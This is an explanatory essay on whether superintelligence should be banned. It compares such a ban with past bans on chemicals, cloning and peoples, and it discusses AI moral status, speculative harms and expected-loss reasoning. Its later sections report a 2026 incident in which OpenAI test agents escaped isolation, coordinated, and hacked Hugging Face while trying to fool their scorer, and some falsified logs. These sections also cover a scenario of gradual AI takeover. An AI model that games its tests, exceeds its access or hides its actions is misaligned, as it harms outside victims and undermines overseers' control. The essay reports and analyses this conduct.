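Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were gases used in refrigerators, aerosol cans and foam, and they damaged the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet light. Supporters of an AI ban like to cite the ban on CFCs, and Time's *The AI Ban We Need* (2025) includes it as a case of the world coming together quickly. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987, two years after scientists reported the ozone hole over Antarctica, and production has since fallen by around 99%. In 2018, atmospheric scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years. They traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell again after Chinese authorities acted. Governments had two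 advantages with CFCs that they would lack with superintelligence. Chemical companies could sell substitutes, and illegal emissions ended up in air that anyone could sample.

Governments banned human cloning before it existed, although people sometimes object that such bans are impossible. Dolly the sheep's birth, announced in 1997, suggested that cloning a person might be possible, and dozens of countries soon outlawed it. Members of a religious sect claimed in 2002 to have produced a cloned baby but never offered evidence. Researchers in China have since cloned monkeys, so biology is probably not the only obstacle to cloning humans.

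Heritable gene editing changes an embryo's DNA in ways the resulting person can pass on to children. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui revealed that twin girls had been born from embryos he had edited to make them resistant to HIV, and a third child followed. A Chinese court sent him to prison for three years, and the government later made the practice a specific crime. No other births are known, although American startups have begun raising money for research on embryo editing. Weird Things' *why regulating a.i. should have nothing to do with a.i. itself* (2019) responds to critics of regulation who took the case as proof that rules are useless, arguing that some people drive drunk despite the law and nobody concludes that drunk driving should be legal.

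That answer works for embryos and cars, where one violation harms a few people. *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project* (Korzekwa, 2023) says that even a ban as successful as the restrictions on nuclear power would not be good enough if a single AI system could endanger the whole world.

A reader of Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander's blog, also objected that the great powers already had nuclear, biological and chemical weapons when they signed treaties about them, so they were limiting arsenals they had rather than agreeing never to build them. Human cloning shows that countries can refrain from developing a technology. But a cloned human would give a government no advantage in a war, while the first superintelligence might give it an overwhelming one.

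### The size of the temptation

People gave up little by obeying the bans that held best. Few customers wanted a clone, generals doubted the usefulness of germs that could infect their own troops, and chemical companies had other products to sell. AI Impacts set up its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* to find harder cases, in which somebody could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back because of harm that would mainly fall on others.

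Korzekwa summarises three of these studies, on geoengineering, nuclear power and vaccine testing. Spraying particles into the upper atmosphere could offset global warming at a cost of $1 billion to $10 billion a year, with benefits of $1 trillion to $10 trillion. Hardly anyone has tried it, and opposition from climate scientists and activists has prevented even small experiments. Safety rules have made American nuclear plants ten times more expensive to build, and Italy banned nuclear power altogether. During the covid pandemic, researchers could have tested vaccines faster by deliberately infecting volunteers, but medical ethics boards stood in the way. Having a vaccine a month earlier might have saved many thousands of lives.

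These sums are comparable with the money in AI. Companies were spending around $100 billion a year on it in 2023 and now spend far more. However, Korzekwa doubts that the temptation was so large. A cooler planet would benefit everyone, so no company could charge for it, and Pfizer would not have earned much more by finishing its vaccine a month sooner. AI companies can sell subscriptions, and he expects their profits to be easier to collect than those from nuclear power or geoengineering, which would give them a stronger reason to resist a ban.

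Restraint in science can also depend on a few people. After the climate scientist Paul Crutzen broke the taboo on geoengineering with a 2006 paper, the number of papers on the subject grew more than twentyfold in two years. AI researchers never had such a taboo, and many thousands have built careers on making models more capable.

Some writers accept that people could stop AI but think only tyranny would keep it stopped. *Muddling along is more likely than dystopia*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes and disputes Matthew Barnett's prediction that an indefinite pause would eventually require "a worldwide police state". None of the bans in the table needed a police state, but none of them had to prevent every violation for decades either, and that requirement is what would create pressure for surveillance.

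### Which kind of AI is more like the weather?

AI models already in use are more like the weather than superintelligence is, at least when their developers have published the weights and can no longer recall them. Governments have to treat copies of these models somewhat as they treat storms, by preparing for the damage and limiting it. Prohibition is also a useful comparison, because anyone with a decent computer can run a small image generator, much as anyone with sugar and yeast could make alcohol at home.

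Unlike a storm, a downloaded model does not grow stronger on its own. A copy of Stable Diffusion 1.5 has the same abilities it had in 2022 unless somebody has retrained it, and a law can forbid retraining. The weather comparison hardly fits models with closed weights, since their developers can switch them off.

The weather comparison fits superintelligence worst for now, because nobody has built it and an attempt would probably need thousands of chips. Supporters therefore say a ban could leave the public's chatbots alone. *Can a technology really be stopped?*, published by If Anyone Builds It to accompany a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, says that most people would not feel the effects, except that ChatGPT would change less often.

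A ban on selling current AI might also slow the development of superintelligence, by depriving companies of revenue and experience. Korzekwa compares this to nuclear plants, which became cheaper with each doubling of capacity until about 1970, when opposition and regulation cut the number of new ones and engineers lost the chance to learn from building them. He is very unsure that a ban would have this effect on AI, because laboratories may be able to make dangerous progress without selling anything.

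Knowledge of how to train large models has also spread in a way that chips have not. The Business Standard columnist argued that nobody can stop knowledge once it is public, and many of the methods a developer of superintelligence would start from are in published papers. Few organisations have the computing power to use these methods on a large scale. But if the computing power needed keeps falling until a small group could train a superintelligence on a few machines, Worstall's comparison to the tide will fit much better than it does today.

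## Is a ban on AI like the historical bans on peoples?

Some people compare AI to a group of newcomers rather than to a flood. Unlike a flood, newcomers have interests, so a law against them can be unjust even if it works. Governments have banned whole peoples many times, usually out of fear, and almost everyone now condemns those laws.

### AI as a foreigner

Hardly anyone compares a ban on AI directly to the expulsion of a people. The economist Robin Hanson comes closest. In 2022 he likened concerns about AI to those people had often voiced about letting too many foreigners immigrate, according to the forum post *Robin Hanson asks why not wait on AI risk*. He developed the idea in *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (2023), a Quillette essay opposing the six-month pause. Hanson accuses people who fear AI of "othering" it, or marking it out as a group to treat with suspicion, exclusion or hostility.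 He argues that in recent centuries people have usually done better by trading with their enemies than by isolating them.

As evidence, Hanson reports in *AI Risk Convo Synthesis* that, among more than a dozen people he invited to discuss the risks of AI, those who feel most partial to humans also tend to expect AIs to be selfish, deceptive and much alike. He says people who are partial to their own race, gender or nation think about outsiders in a similar way. But someone who had concluded for other reasons that AIs would be selfish and deceptive would also side with humans, and Hanson concedes that the cause can run in both directions. He also quotes a YouGov survey of 20,810 American adults, in which concern about AI ending humanity did not differ meaningfully by political party. Americans' views on immigration do differ a great deal by party, so fear of AI is probably not just the same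 prejudice applied to AI.

The historian Yuval Noah Harari uses the comparison for the opposite purpose. In a talk at Davos in January 2026, which Digital Watch's *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity* (2026) transcribes, he warned of millions of "AI immigrants" that will travel at the speed of light and need no visas. People who worry about human immigrants say they take jobs, change the culture and may be disloyal. Harari doubted that this was true of all human immigrants but said it would "definitely be true of the AI immigrants", whose loyalty would probably be to a company or government in China or the United States. He asked leaders whether their countries would recognise AIs as legal persons, able to own property and file lawsuits, but he didn't propose banning them.

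Grace, whose arms-race game suggested that a race is not always rational, makes a similar comparison. In an April 2026 essay, Grace points out that large influxes of newcomers have often alarmed societies, and that companies can create AI agents far faster than people can have children. In a shorter piece, *AI: Artificial Immigrants*, which a blog reposted that June, Grace calls AI the conservative nightmare of immigration come true, but leaves open whether the nightmare fairly describes human immigrants.

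Forum debates on banning AI seldom mention bans on peoples. In *What could a policy banning AGI look like*, one contributor uses a historical people as a warning, but he likens them to the country that adopts the ban. He compares its army to Chinese soldiers facing machine guns and modern warships.

Hanson compares the fears but not the laws, so the full analogy is a reconstruction from his premises. Kings and legislatures banned peoples because they feared what the members might do, without asking what any individual had done. Supporters of a ban on superintelligence fear what a class of minds might do, and they would forbid every member of that class before any had acted. If the earlier bans were wrong because they punished individuals for what their group might do, a ban on superintelligence is wrong too.

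### England's expulsion of the Jews

On 18 July 1290, King Edward I ordered all Jews to leave England by 1 November. Historians now usually put the number of Jews expelled at two or three thousand. Edward acted by royal decree, with written orders to the county sheriffs. In 1275 he had forbidden Jews to lend money at interest, and a few years later his officials arrested hundreds of them on charges of clipping silver from coins and hanged many. Parliament granted him an exceptionally large tax in 1290, and the expulsion probably helped to win its consent.

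Edward told the sheriffs to protect the Jews on their way to the ports, and most left by the deadline. The Crown took their houses and the debts that Christians owed them. One ship's captain abandoned his passengers to drown on a sandbank in the Thames estuary.

The ban held imperfectly for more than 350 years. Converts to Christianity could stay, and small groups of merchants from Spain and Portugal practised Judaism secretly in Tudor and Stuart London. In 1655 Menasseh ben Israel, a rabbi from Amsterdam, petitioned Oliver Cromwell to readmit the Jews. Two judges advised a conference at Whitehall that no law prevented their return, since the expulsion had been an act of the king. The conference broke up without a decision, and nobody ever formally repealed Edward's order. But Cromwell allowed Jews to worship privately, and by 1657 they had a synagogue and a burial ground in London.

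### The Chinese Exclusion Act

The American ban was a statute, the Chinese Exclusion Act, which President Chester Arthur signed on 6 May 1882. It suspended the immigration of Chinese labourers for ten years and barred Chinese immigrants from becoming citizens, though merchants, students, teachers and travellers could still enter. Congress justified it by declaring that the arrival of Chinese labourers "endangers the good order of certain localities".

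Congress then made the ban harsher. In 1888 it cancelled the re-entry certificates of about 20,000 labourers who had gone abroad. In 1892 it required Chinese labourers to obtain certificates of residence or face deportation. The Supreme Court upheld both laws, and in 1902 Congress extended exclusion indefinitely.

From 1910 many arrivals passed through Angel Island in San Francisco Bay, where officials held some for months and questioned them about details of their home villages. Thousands of people got in anyway. The fire of 1906 had destroyed San Francisco's birth records, so Chinese residents could claim to be American-born citizens, and other men entered as their "paper sons", with false names and memorised family histories. The Chinese population still fell from about 107,000 in 1890 to about 62,000 in 1920. Congress repealed the exclusion laws in December 1943, when China was an ally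 against Japan, and replaced them with a quota of 105 immigrants a year.

Both bans were grave wrongs, and comparing them to a ban on software does not make them less serious. Officials took homes, livelihoods and families from people because of their descent or religion, and some of those people died.

### What exclusion required

The two cases are evidence that governments can sometimes keep out what they fear. England removed nearly all its Jews, and the United States sharply reduced its Chinese population. To do this, the American government needed a permanent bureaucracy, with certificates and interrogations that also burdened American citizens of Chinese descent.

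But both governments only wanted people out of their own territory. Many of the Jews whom Edward expelled settled in France, which did not defeat his purpose. A country that banned superintelligence would gain little if the developers moved to France. The American ban could also achieve most of what its supporters wanted even if thousands of paper sons got in, whereas one hidden superintelligence might make a worldwide ban fail.

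The comparison fits current systems better than it fits superintelligence. An American official could stop a labourer at a port because he had to arrive by ship, but, as Harari points out, a chatbot on a foreign computer can serve users anywhere. Someone can also give a banned open-weights model a false identity by modifying it slightly and publishing it under a new name. An inspector would then have to test the model to discover where it came from.

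### Membership and conduct

The bans on peoples were unjust partly because they punished people for belonging to a group, and officials did not have to prove anything else about them. A Jewish child in York in 1290 had not lent money or clipped a coin, and a Chinese labourer had no way to show that he was not a danger to good order.

A ban on superintelligence would resemble the historical bans on peoples in one way, because it would forbid a system for what it could do, before it had done anything. However, the ability to overthrow a government is evidence of danger, while a person's ancestry is not. The law would also punish human developers for their own conduct, since they would have built the system after the legislature prohibited it.

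The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Does AI risk “other” the AIs?*, replies to Hanson that "not all fear is hatred". If a man named Bob likes to murder people, it is reasonable to fear him and try to control him, even though he is "different". Carlsmith adds that ethics always has to draw lines. People think they may own a laptop but not a slave, and they need a relevant difference between the two to justify this. He also warns that people have often mistaken harmless differences for dangerous ones.

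The answer depends largely on whether AIs will be dangerous. Hanson expects companies to design AIs to think roughly as humans do, because the AIs will have to fit into jobs made for humans. He also thinks that laws and the fear of punishment do more than kindness to keep most people peaceful, and that they would restrain AIs too. Carlsmith thinks Hanson gives too little argument for this. A system can learn to do a job without acquiring the values of the people who used to do it, and the law might not restrain AIs that held most of the physical power.

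Hanson makes a stronger objection when he argues against treating AIs as a single bloc. Exclusionists often imagined Jews or Chinese people acting as one. A reader of Carlsmith's essay adds that intelligent humans could in theory unite against everyone else, but they do not think of themselves as a side, and perhaps AIs will not either. Any AI that planned a revolt would risk exposure each time it told another. This is a good reason to doubt stories in which all AIs rebel at once. But copies of one model have much more in common than intelligent humans do, and OpenAI's agents did cooperate in the summer's attack.

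### Could a ban wrong an AI?

Hanson's argument about fear does not depend on whether AIs are conscious, because people can be mistaken about the danger of a machine that feels nothing. He declines to speculate about when AIs might become conscious agents, saying that it would not much affect his analysis. But the claim that a ban would be unjust to AIs, as the expulsions were to people, requires that AIs have interests that count morally. If they don't, a ban may still be foolish, but it can't wrong them.

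Many philosophers think that only beings able to feel have such interests. Harari told his audience that there was "zero evidence" so far that AIs can feel anything, and that they are "obviously not persons". A chatbot's claims about its feelings are poor evidence, because developers trained it on an enormous amount of human writing about feelings. But no accepted theory of consciousness settles the matter. A reader of Hanson's blog argued that AIs may not have real values at all, but conceded that people have often wrongly believed the same of other tribes.

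Opponents of superintelligence can believe that an AI's suffering would matter as much as a human's and still want nobody to build one. Carlsmith says that the people most worried about AI are generally willing to care about the welfare of digital minds, if those minds can feel.

### Refusing to create and choosing to destroy

Even if a superintelligence would have interests, a ban on building one would not frustrate them, because the superintelligence would never exist. The historical bans harmed people who already existed. A labourer in Guangdong in 1883 had plans, debts and perhaps a brother in California, and the Chinese Exclusion Act made his life worse.

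Carlsmith illustrates the difference with a boulder rolling towards a button that would create Sally, who cares only about making paperclips. Someone diverts the boulder to another button, which creates Bill, who has ordinary moral principles. Carlsmith denies that diverting the boulder brainwashes Sally, since she never existed.

Even if a superintelligence would be glad that nobody had banned it, that would not show that building it was right. Carlsmith argues that almost any being is glad to have been created with the values it has. Beings carelessly created with a desire to maximise suffering would be glad too. Some philosophers think that the world is worse if a happy being never comes to exist. On their view, a ban could be a real moral loss, but unlike the expulsion of 1290, it would have no victims.

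The analogy is therefore a stronger objection to deleting current systems than to never building superintelligence. If GPT-6.2 Astra had interests, which nobody has shown, an order to erase every copy might be something like killing. The same objection would apply to Sanders and Casar's requirement to destroy any superintelligence that somebody had built. Governments can use force against a dangerous person, but they normally need evidence about that person. By the same standard, they would at least have to examine the particular model before destroying it.

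A ban on selling or running a model would do less harm than erasing it, because the developer could store the weights and run the model again later. Anthropic promised in November 2025 to preserve the weights of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists, partly because the models' moral status is uncertain. It is also unclear who a shutdown would harm. If each conversation were a separate being, companies would already be ending millions of them a day without a ban.

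A model might even benefit from a ban on its use. Edward stopped people from living where they wanted, but a model has not chosen to answer questions all day for a company's customers. If it could mind the work, its situation would be more like slavery than immigration. Hanson himself warns against enslaving AIs that could plausibly resent it, and says the main danger is that people will deny them freedom out of fear.

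### Metzinger's moratorium

The German philosopher Thomas Metzinger wants a ban for the sake of the AIs. In *Artificial Suffering* (2021), he calls for a worldwide ban until 2050 on research that aims at artificial consciousness or knowingly risks creating it. Governments could lift the ban earlier, extend it or narrow it as scientists learned more.

Metzinger argues that nobody should risk greatly increasing the world's suffering without very good reasons. If machines became able to suffer, people might copy them until they outnumbered humans, and the result could be irreversible. Nobody can calculate the risk, because nobody has a good theory of consciousness or of suffering in machines, and he thinks it is unethical to take such a large risk blindly. He also gives preventing suffering priority over creating happiness. Someone who weighed the two equally might accept the risk if most artificial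 minds were likely to have good lives.

Metzinger lists four conditions that he believes any system must meet to suffer. It must be conscious, and it must have a conscious model of itself, so that it experiences the suffering as its own. Some of its states must feel bad. It must also be unable to recognise its model of itself as just a model, so that it cannot distance itself from those states. If he is right, developers could prevent suffering by reliably blocking any one of the four, though they would need to know how to detect that condition. Metzinger fears that companies may have a reason not to do this, because a machine that suffered when it failed might learn faster.

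His moratorium would cover different systems than the bills against superintelligence would. He sees no necessary link between intelligence and consciousness, so it would forbid a simple machine that might suffer intensely but allow a superintelligence that felt nothing. It would also be hard to enforce, because inspectors would need the theory he says is missing to tell which projects risked creating consciousness. He admits that the research needed to prevent artificial suffering might produce the first case of it.

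*Questioning the Moratorium on Synthetic Phenomenology* (2024) calls Metzinger's argument unsound as it stands and says it rests on a category error, which means treating something as a kind of thing it is not. If machines are the wrong kind of thing to suffer, Metzinger's ban would protect nobody. But then a ban on superintelligence could not wrong the machines either, and the comparison with expelled peoples would fail for the same reason.

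If machines might suffer, Metzinger's proposal is a challenge for anyone who opposes a ban out of concern for AI. He writes that possible persons who have not yet come into existence "do not suffer", so a ban on creating conscious machines harms none of them and may spare some a terrible life. That reasoning doesn't apply to a conscious machine that already exists. Switching it off might be merciful if it were in constant pain, but its owners would need a much better reason to switch off a contented one.

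## Can harms that have not happened justify a ban?

Metzinger would forbid research because of suffering that, as far as anyone knows, no machine has ever felt. People who want to ban superintelligence also rely mainly on speculative harms, meaning damage that they predict from an argument or a trend but that has not yet occurred. Present harms are those an AI system has already done to identifiable people or organisations. Since 2023, critics have complained that speculative harms distract from present ones.

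### The quarrel over the pause letter

On 31 March 2023 Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell responded to the letter that asked for a six-month pause, which had cited their paper on the dangers of large language models. In a statement for DAIR (2023), the research institute Gebru founded, they complained that the letter addressed none of the harms AI companies were already causing. They said that companies were exploiting workers and taking other people's data on a massive scale, that synthetic text and pictures were spreading prejudice and making information less reliable, and that a handful of people were gaining power over everyone else.

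They thought talk of "powerful digital minds" made this worse because it exaggerates what the systems can do, so people trust a chatbot's answers too readily. They also thought it makes the machine seem responsible for harm when the company that built it is responsible. Mitchell said that ignoring active harms was "a privilege that some of us don't have", according to Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*.

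They called for regulation, but not for a ban on GPT-4. They wanted companies to disclose their training data and model designs, tell people when they are looking at synthetic media, and be accountable for what their products generate. They also wanted the people most affected, such as artists and gig workers, to have a say. So neither side asked for existing products to be withdrawn.

In *Big bang, low bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2024) replies to a similar complaint in a *Nature* editorial. He argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. People usually learn about a danger from accidents and then fix it. Nobody would be left to do that after human extinction, so proof of the danger would come too late.

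Price's main example is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Engineers had warned the day before that rubber seals in the booster rockets could fail in the cold. A NASA official asked whether they wanted him to delay the launch until April. Price thinks Nature's editors made the same kind of mistake about AI by dismissing leading scientists' warnings without having comparable expertise.

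He thinks regulators have to deal with both kinds of harm. His principle sets a low bar for taking a risk seriously, and meeting that bar is far from enough to justify a ban. The shuttle engineers wanted a delay until the weather was warmer, which would have caused little disruption and ended by itself, whereas a prohibition on superintelligence could last for decades.

### Do warnings of extinction distract people?

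Gebru and her colleagues also claimed that warnings about a distant catastrophe distract people from present harms. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, using three online experiments with 10,800 people. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons that May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Nobody took part twice, and the researchers registered their hypotheses in advance.

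One group read five news headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second group read about AI's immediate risks, a third read about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that only the subject of the reading would differ. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how much they would matter.

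The headlines about extinction made people more worried about it, raising their rating of AI's capability to cause such a disaster by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The headlines did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. In the second experiment, people who had read these headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but this result narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for the number of tests, and the third experiment did not reproduce it. In all groups, people thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

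The experiments are good evidence that a few alarming headlines do not make readers forget about biased software or lost jobs. They are much weaker evidence about the complaint in the DAIR statement, which concerned the public debate and regulators' priorities. A person can rate two dangers as very serious, but a parliamentary committee that spends months on one bill has less time for another. The experiments also did not measure the effect of years of such coverage, and they took place two years before the incidents of 2026.

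Talking about present harms may help campaigners more than their critics suppose. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found evidence that concern about AI rises when the message is about jobs, relationships or mental health. They say that campaigns about extinction have not produced lasting public pressure.

### Precaution and expected loss

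The precautionary principle is a rule for governments that face an uncertain danger. Under the version in the 1992 Rio Declaration, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. Stricter versions put the burden of proof on whoever wants to do the risky thing. The 2025 Statement on Superintelligence follows a strict version, since it requires a scientific consensus on safety.

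The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has objected that a strict version of the precautionary principle, applied consistently, forbids everything. If regulators keep a new drug off the market until its makers have proved it harmless, they prevent its side effects, but people go on dying of the disease it could treat. A ban on advanced AI would also carry risks, so precaution alone cannot settle whether to impose one.

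The expected-loss argument tries to weigh the risks on both sides. It multiplies the size of each loss by its probability, then compares the totals with and without a ban. Suppose that superintelligence, if it went wrong, would kill all 8 billion people now alive. Let p be the probability of this without a ban, r the share of that risk which a ban would remove, and B the number of people who would die because the ban delayed new medicines. The ban saves more lives than it costs, on average, if

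p × r × 8 billion > B.

Every figure in the following table is invented. The first row assumes a 5% risk, a ban that removes a fifth of it, and 40 million deaths from delayed medicines. Each other row changes one assumption.

| Risk without a ban (p) | Effect of the ban on that risk (r) | Expected lives saved | Lives lost to delay (B) | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Removes 20% of it | 80 million | 40 million | 40 million saved |
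| 1% | Removes 20% of it | 16 million | 40 million | 24 million lost |
| 5% | Removes 5% of it | 20 million | 40 million | 20 million lost |
| 5% | Removes 20% of it | 80 million | 100 million | 20 million lost |
| 5% | Adds 10% to it | −40 million | 40 million | 80 million lost |

Changing any one of the three assumptions can reverse the conclusion. Public debate is mostly about p, but a person who puts the risk at 5% should still oppose a ban that hardly anyone would obey. The last row represents the fear that a ban would let a more careless developer take the lead. With the first row's values for r and B, the ban breaks even when p is 2.5%.

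The calculation also depends on whose lives count. Someone who cares equally about the people who would otherwise be born later, and supposes there would be a hundred times as many of them as are alive now, would favour the same ban at a risk of only about 0.025%. If the future population were large enough, almost any risk would be enough to justify the ban. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging, after a story in which an unarmed mugger gets a man's wallet by promising him an astronomically large reward. Price accepts that the objection is reasonable in general, but replies that the AI risks scientists have claimed are very far from tiny.

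### What if nobody knows the probability?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, reject the whole calculation in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They argue that a sound probability estimate needs either past cases, such as the car accidents an insurer counts, or a precise model, such as the known composition of a poker deck. Neither exists for superintelligence, so forecasters rely on personal judgement, and their judgements about AI often differ by orders of magnitude.

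Narayanan and Kapoor use "speculative" more narrowly than most people do. They call a risk speculative if nobody yet knows whether it is zero and more research could settle the question. For example, in early 2025 astronomers gave an asteroid called YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further measurements settled the question. Narayanan and Kapoor put a catastrophe from misaligned AI in the same category, and recommend finding out more before restricting anyone. This approach works well for an asteroid seven years away, but less well if we could only settle the question by observing the catastrophe.

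Price replies that governments often have to act on rough and disputed probabilities, because doing nothing is also a choice. The shuttle engineers had no large trials to rely on either. NASA's managers aimed for one catastrophic failure in 100,000 launches, while engineers whom the physicist Richard Feynman surveyed put the risk at about one in 100. The engineers were much closer, since two of the 135 shuttle flights ended in disaster.

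But NASA could compare its estimates with a record of flights, and nobody will have such a record for superintelligence. Hoes and Gilardi mention a survey of machine learning researchers in which the median answer was a 5% chance that human-level AI would lead to an outcome such as extinction. That is twice the break-even risk in the invented example, and Hinton's 10 to 20% is higher still, but nobody can show that a sceptic who says 0.1% is wrong. The effect of a ban on the risk is at least as uncertain. The arithmetic can help two people find where they disagree, but they have to supply the estimates themselves.

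Narayanan and Kapoor also object on moral grounds that a liberal state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. The obvious reply is that a company that builds a dangerous system imposes a risk on people who never agreed to it, and some of them reasonably reject the company's belief that the system is safe.

### What OpenAI's agents damaged

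One of the speculative harms happened in July 2026. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company had reduced several models' safeguards to test how well they could exploit weaknesses in software. It ran many agents, or copies of a model working on separate tasks, and meant to keep most of them isolated from one another and from the internet. The agents got around both restrictions and broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing website.

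OpenAI let three outside researchers work on its premises for six days, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). One of them, Ajeya Cotra, gives her personal view in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026). About 1,200 agents found a way to communicate, and 700 of them worked together on the attack. In less than a week they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

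The agents were trying to pass the test. They had already found a way to work out the answers without doing the tasks, but they expected the automated scorer to check their method as well as their answers. Cotra says most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face were looking for information about the scorer so they could fool it. OpenAI's scorer did not check their method, so the attack did not improve their results.

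The attack did limited damage. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports unauthorised access to some internal datasets and to credentials for its services. The company found no sign that anyone had tampered with the public models it hosts. It rebuilt the affected machines, replaced credentials, brought in forensic specialists and reported the attack to the police. On 16 July it was still checking whether customers or partners had lost data. OpenAI's agents had also taken over an application belonging to a customer of another company, Modal, and gained full control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI says its customers' data and its products were unaffected. None of these accounts mentions an injury or a death.

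Other companies disclosed similar incidents. MeriTalk (2026), a news site about government technology, reports that Anthropic's Claude models got into the real systems of three organisations from test environments run by outside contractors. A Meta model hacked another company after a misconfigured test gave it internet access. Sanders's office cited these incidents to support his bill.

### From a hacked company to a takeover

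Before 2026, the harm from AI agents organising an attack nobody had ordered was speculative. Such an attack has now happened, and legislators can point to its victims. But OpenAI had built the main model behind the attack for internal research, not as a product, so an order to withdraw ChatGPT from sale would not have prevented it. The incident is better evidence for rules about how companies train and test models than for a ban on the chatbots people use.

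The incident is not evidence that anyone has built a superintelligence. The agents were very good at one kind of work, and OpenAI had removed some of their usual safeguards. They also got in each other's way and spent days attacking a company for information that was no use to them. Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face, who helped write the company's technical account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent he studied "wasn't trying to break things" and behaved somewhat cautiously.

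Supporters of a ban can answer that the motive hardly matters. The agents harmed another company in pursuit of a test score, and some of their recorded reasoning included statements that the attack was probably unauthorised. Most arguments that superintelligence would be dangerous also assume a system that pursues a goal and treats people's rules as obstacles, without any malice. Real systems behaved that way in July, which makes this part of the argument much less speculative.

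Cotra goes further, writing that compared with the cheating researchers had seen six months earlier, the attack "feels like" more than half the way to a full AI takeover. She thinks agents will probably be able to keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company by early 2027. They could then weaken the systems meant to detect them and draw newer models into the operation. If the company kept handing over its work to AI, the agents could end up controlling the company, and later perhaps governments that had come to depend on its systems.

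Only the beginning of this has any precedent. The July agents mostly made little effort to hide from people, although some experimented with falsifying their own logs, and OpenAI was able to shut them down. "More than half the way" is an impression, since nobody can measure how close a takeover is. A reader of Cotra's post suggested a simpler description, that the system was just trying very hard to complete its task. Cotra's most worrying point, which doesn't depend on the larger forecast, is that agents that tried to deceive human investigators might have left much less evidence, so the next incident of this kind could be harder to notice.

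### Resilience instead of a ban

Narayanan and Kapoor think governments should prepare for harm from AI instead of trying to keep most people from having powerful AI. They call this resilience. It includes better defences for computer networks, early warning systems, protection for whistleblowers and a requirement to report incidents. They expect these measures to help whether or not anyone builds a superintelligence.

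Kapoor and Narayanan see two faults in restricting powerful AI to a few organisations, which they call nonproliferation. It concentrates power in those organisations, and it fails all at once if somebody finds a cheap way to train a comparable model. In a later essay, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, they add that restricting developers punishes toolmakers for what a few criminals might do with their tools. They recall that the American government once restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Courts and later administrations undid most of those controls, and encryption now protects online banking and shopping.

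The attack on Hugging Face gives their case some support. When the company tried to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events with leading commercial models, the models' safeguards blocked its requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face instead ran an open-weights model, GLM-5.2, on its own computers and finished in hours what would normally have taken days. A law banning every model capable of hacking might have left the defenders without one, though it would also have made OpenAI's agents illegal.

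Other details of the attack also count against their argument. In 2025, they argued that companies would not give an AI system important powers until it had proved itself in less important work. They wrote that a robot that stole paperclips because its owner had asked for them quickly would face "immediate shutdown and redesign". OpenAI's agents had no important powers, but they took some. The first message between them dates from 12 May, and the shutdown came ten weeks later. A team at the company noticed some of the activity later in May, but OpenAI did not connect its agents to the attack until 20 July.

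The objection about toolmakers does not apply to this case either, because the company that built the agents also ran them. The objection is much stronger against a law that would punish a developer for a stranger's crime.

*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from AI forecasters at the AI Futures Project, disputes six of Narayanan and Kapoor's claims, including that AI progress has strict "speed limits" and that people can control an AI safely without giving it the right goals. The disagreement matters because resilience takes time. Schools and hospitals can improve their security over several years, but that is too slow if attackers' abilities double every few months.

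Resilience also requires that people survive, so Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about resilience depends on their view that superintelligence is unlikely to escape control. They acknowledge that some measures they favour, such as releasing open models, could make a superintelligence harder to control, and they advise governments to be ready to change course. They also admit that the United States has so far done little to become more resilient.

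### The benefits a ban would give up

A complete argument about lost benefits would estimate their size, but nobody has a reliable estimate. On the day Sanders and Casar announced their bill, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank in Washington, called it "a profound mistake". Its president, Daniel Castro, said that more capable AI could speed up medical research, raise productivity and lower costs for families (ITIF, 2026). He argued that the benefits of advanced AI "are already tangible", while many of the worst risks remain speculative, and that China would keep developing AI whatever Congress did.

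Castro compares the benefits of one kind of system with the dangers of another. The tangible benefits come from systems people use today, but a ban on superintelligence would forbid systems nobody has built, whose benefits are as speculative as their dangers. A consistent comparison would be between the cures superintelligence might find and the disasters it might cause, or between the benefits of today's chatbots and the harm they do now.

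His complaint is stronger against the actual bill. Its rule on precursors could outlaw leading models already on sale, and its pause would stop companies from improving them, so some of the loss would be immediate and fairly certain. A researcher who uses GPT-6.2 Astra to search for new antibiotics would have to use a weaker model.

Lost benefits are also easy to overlook, because the people who lose them can't be identified. If a ban delayed a cancer drug by five years, some patients would die who would otherwise have lived, and neither they nor their families would ever know that the ban was the reason. Price's rule about watching for what could go badly wrong applies to this danger as well. But a delay, unlike extinction, can be ended, which favours caution. A country that has banned AI by mistake can repeal the law and develop the drug later, although that does not help the patients who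 died in the meantime.

Castro wants safety research and testing to continue alongside the development of more capable systems. Whether this is enough depends on how well safety research keeps up. The July attack happened during a safety test at a company with large resources, which suggests that safety research was falling behind in 2026.

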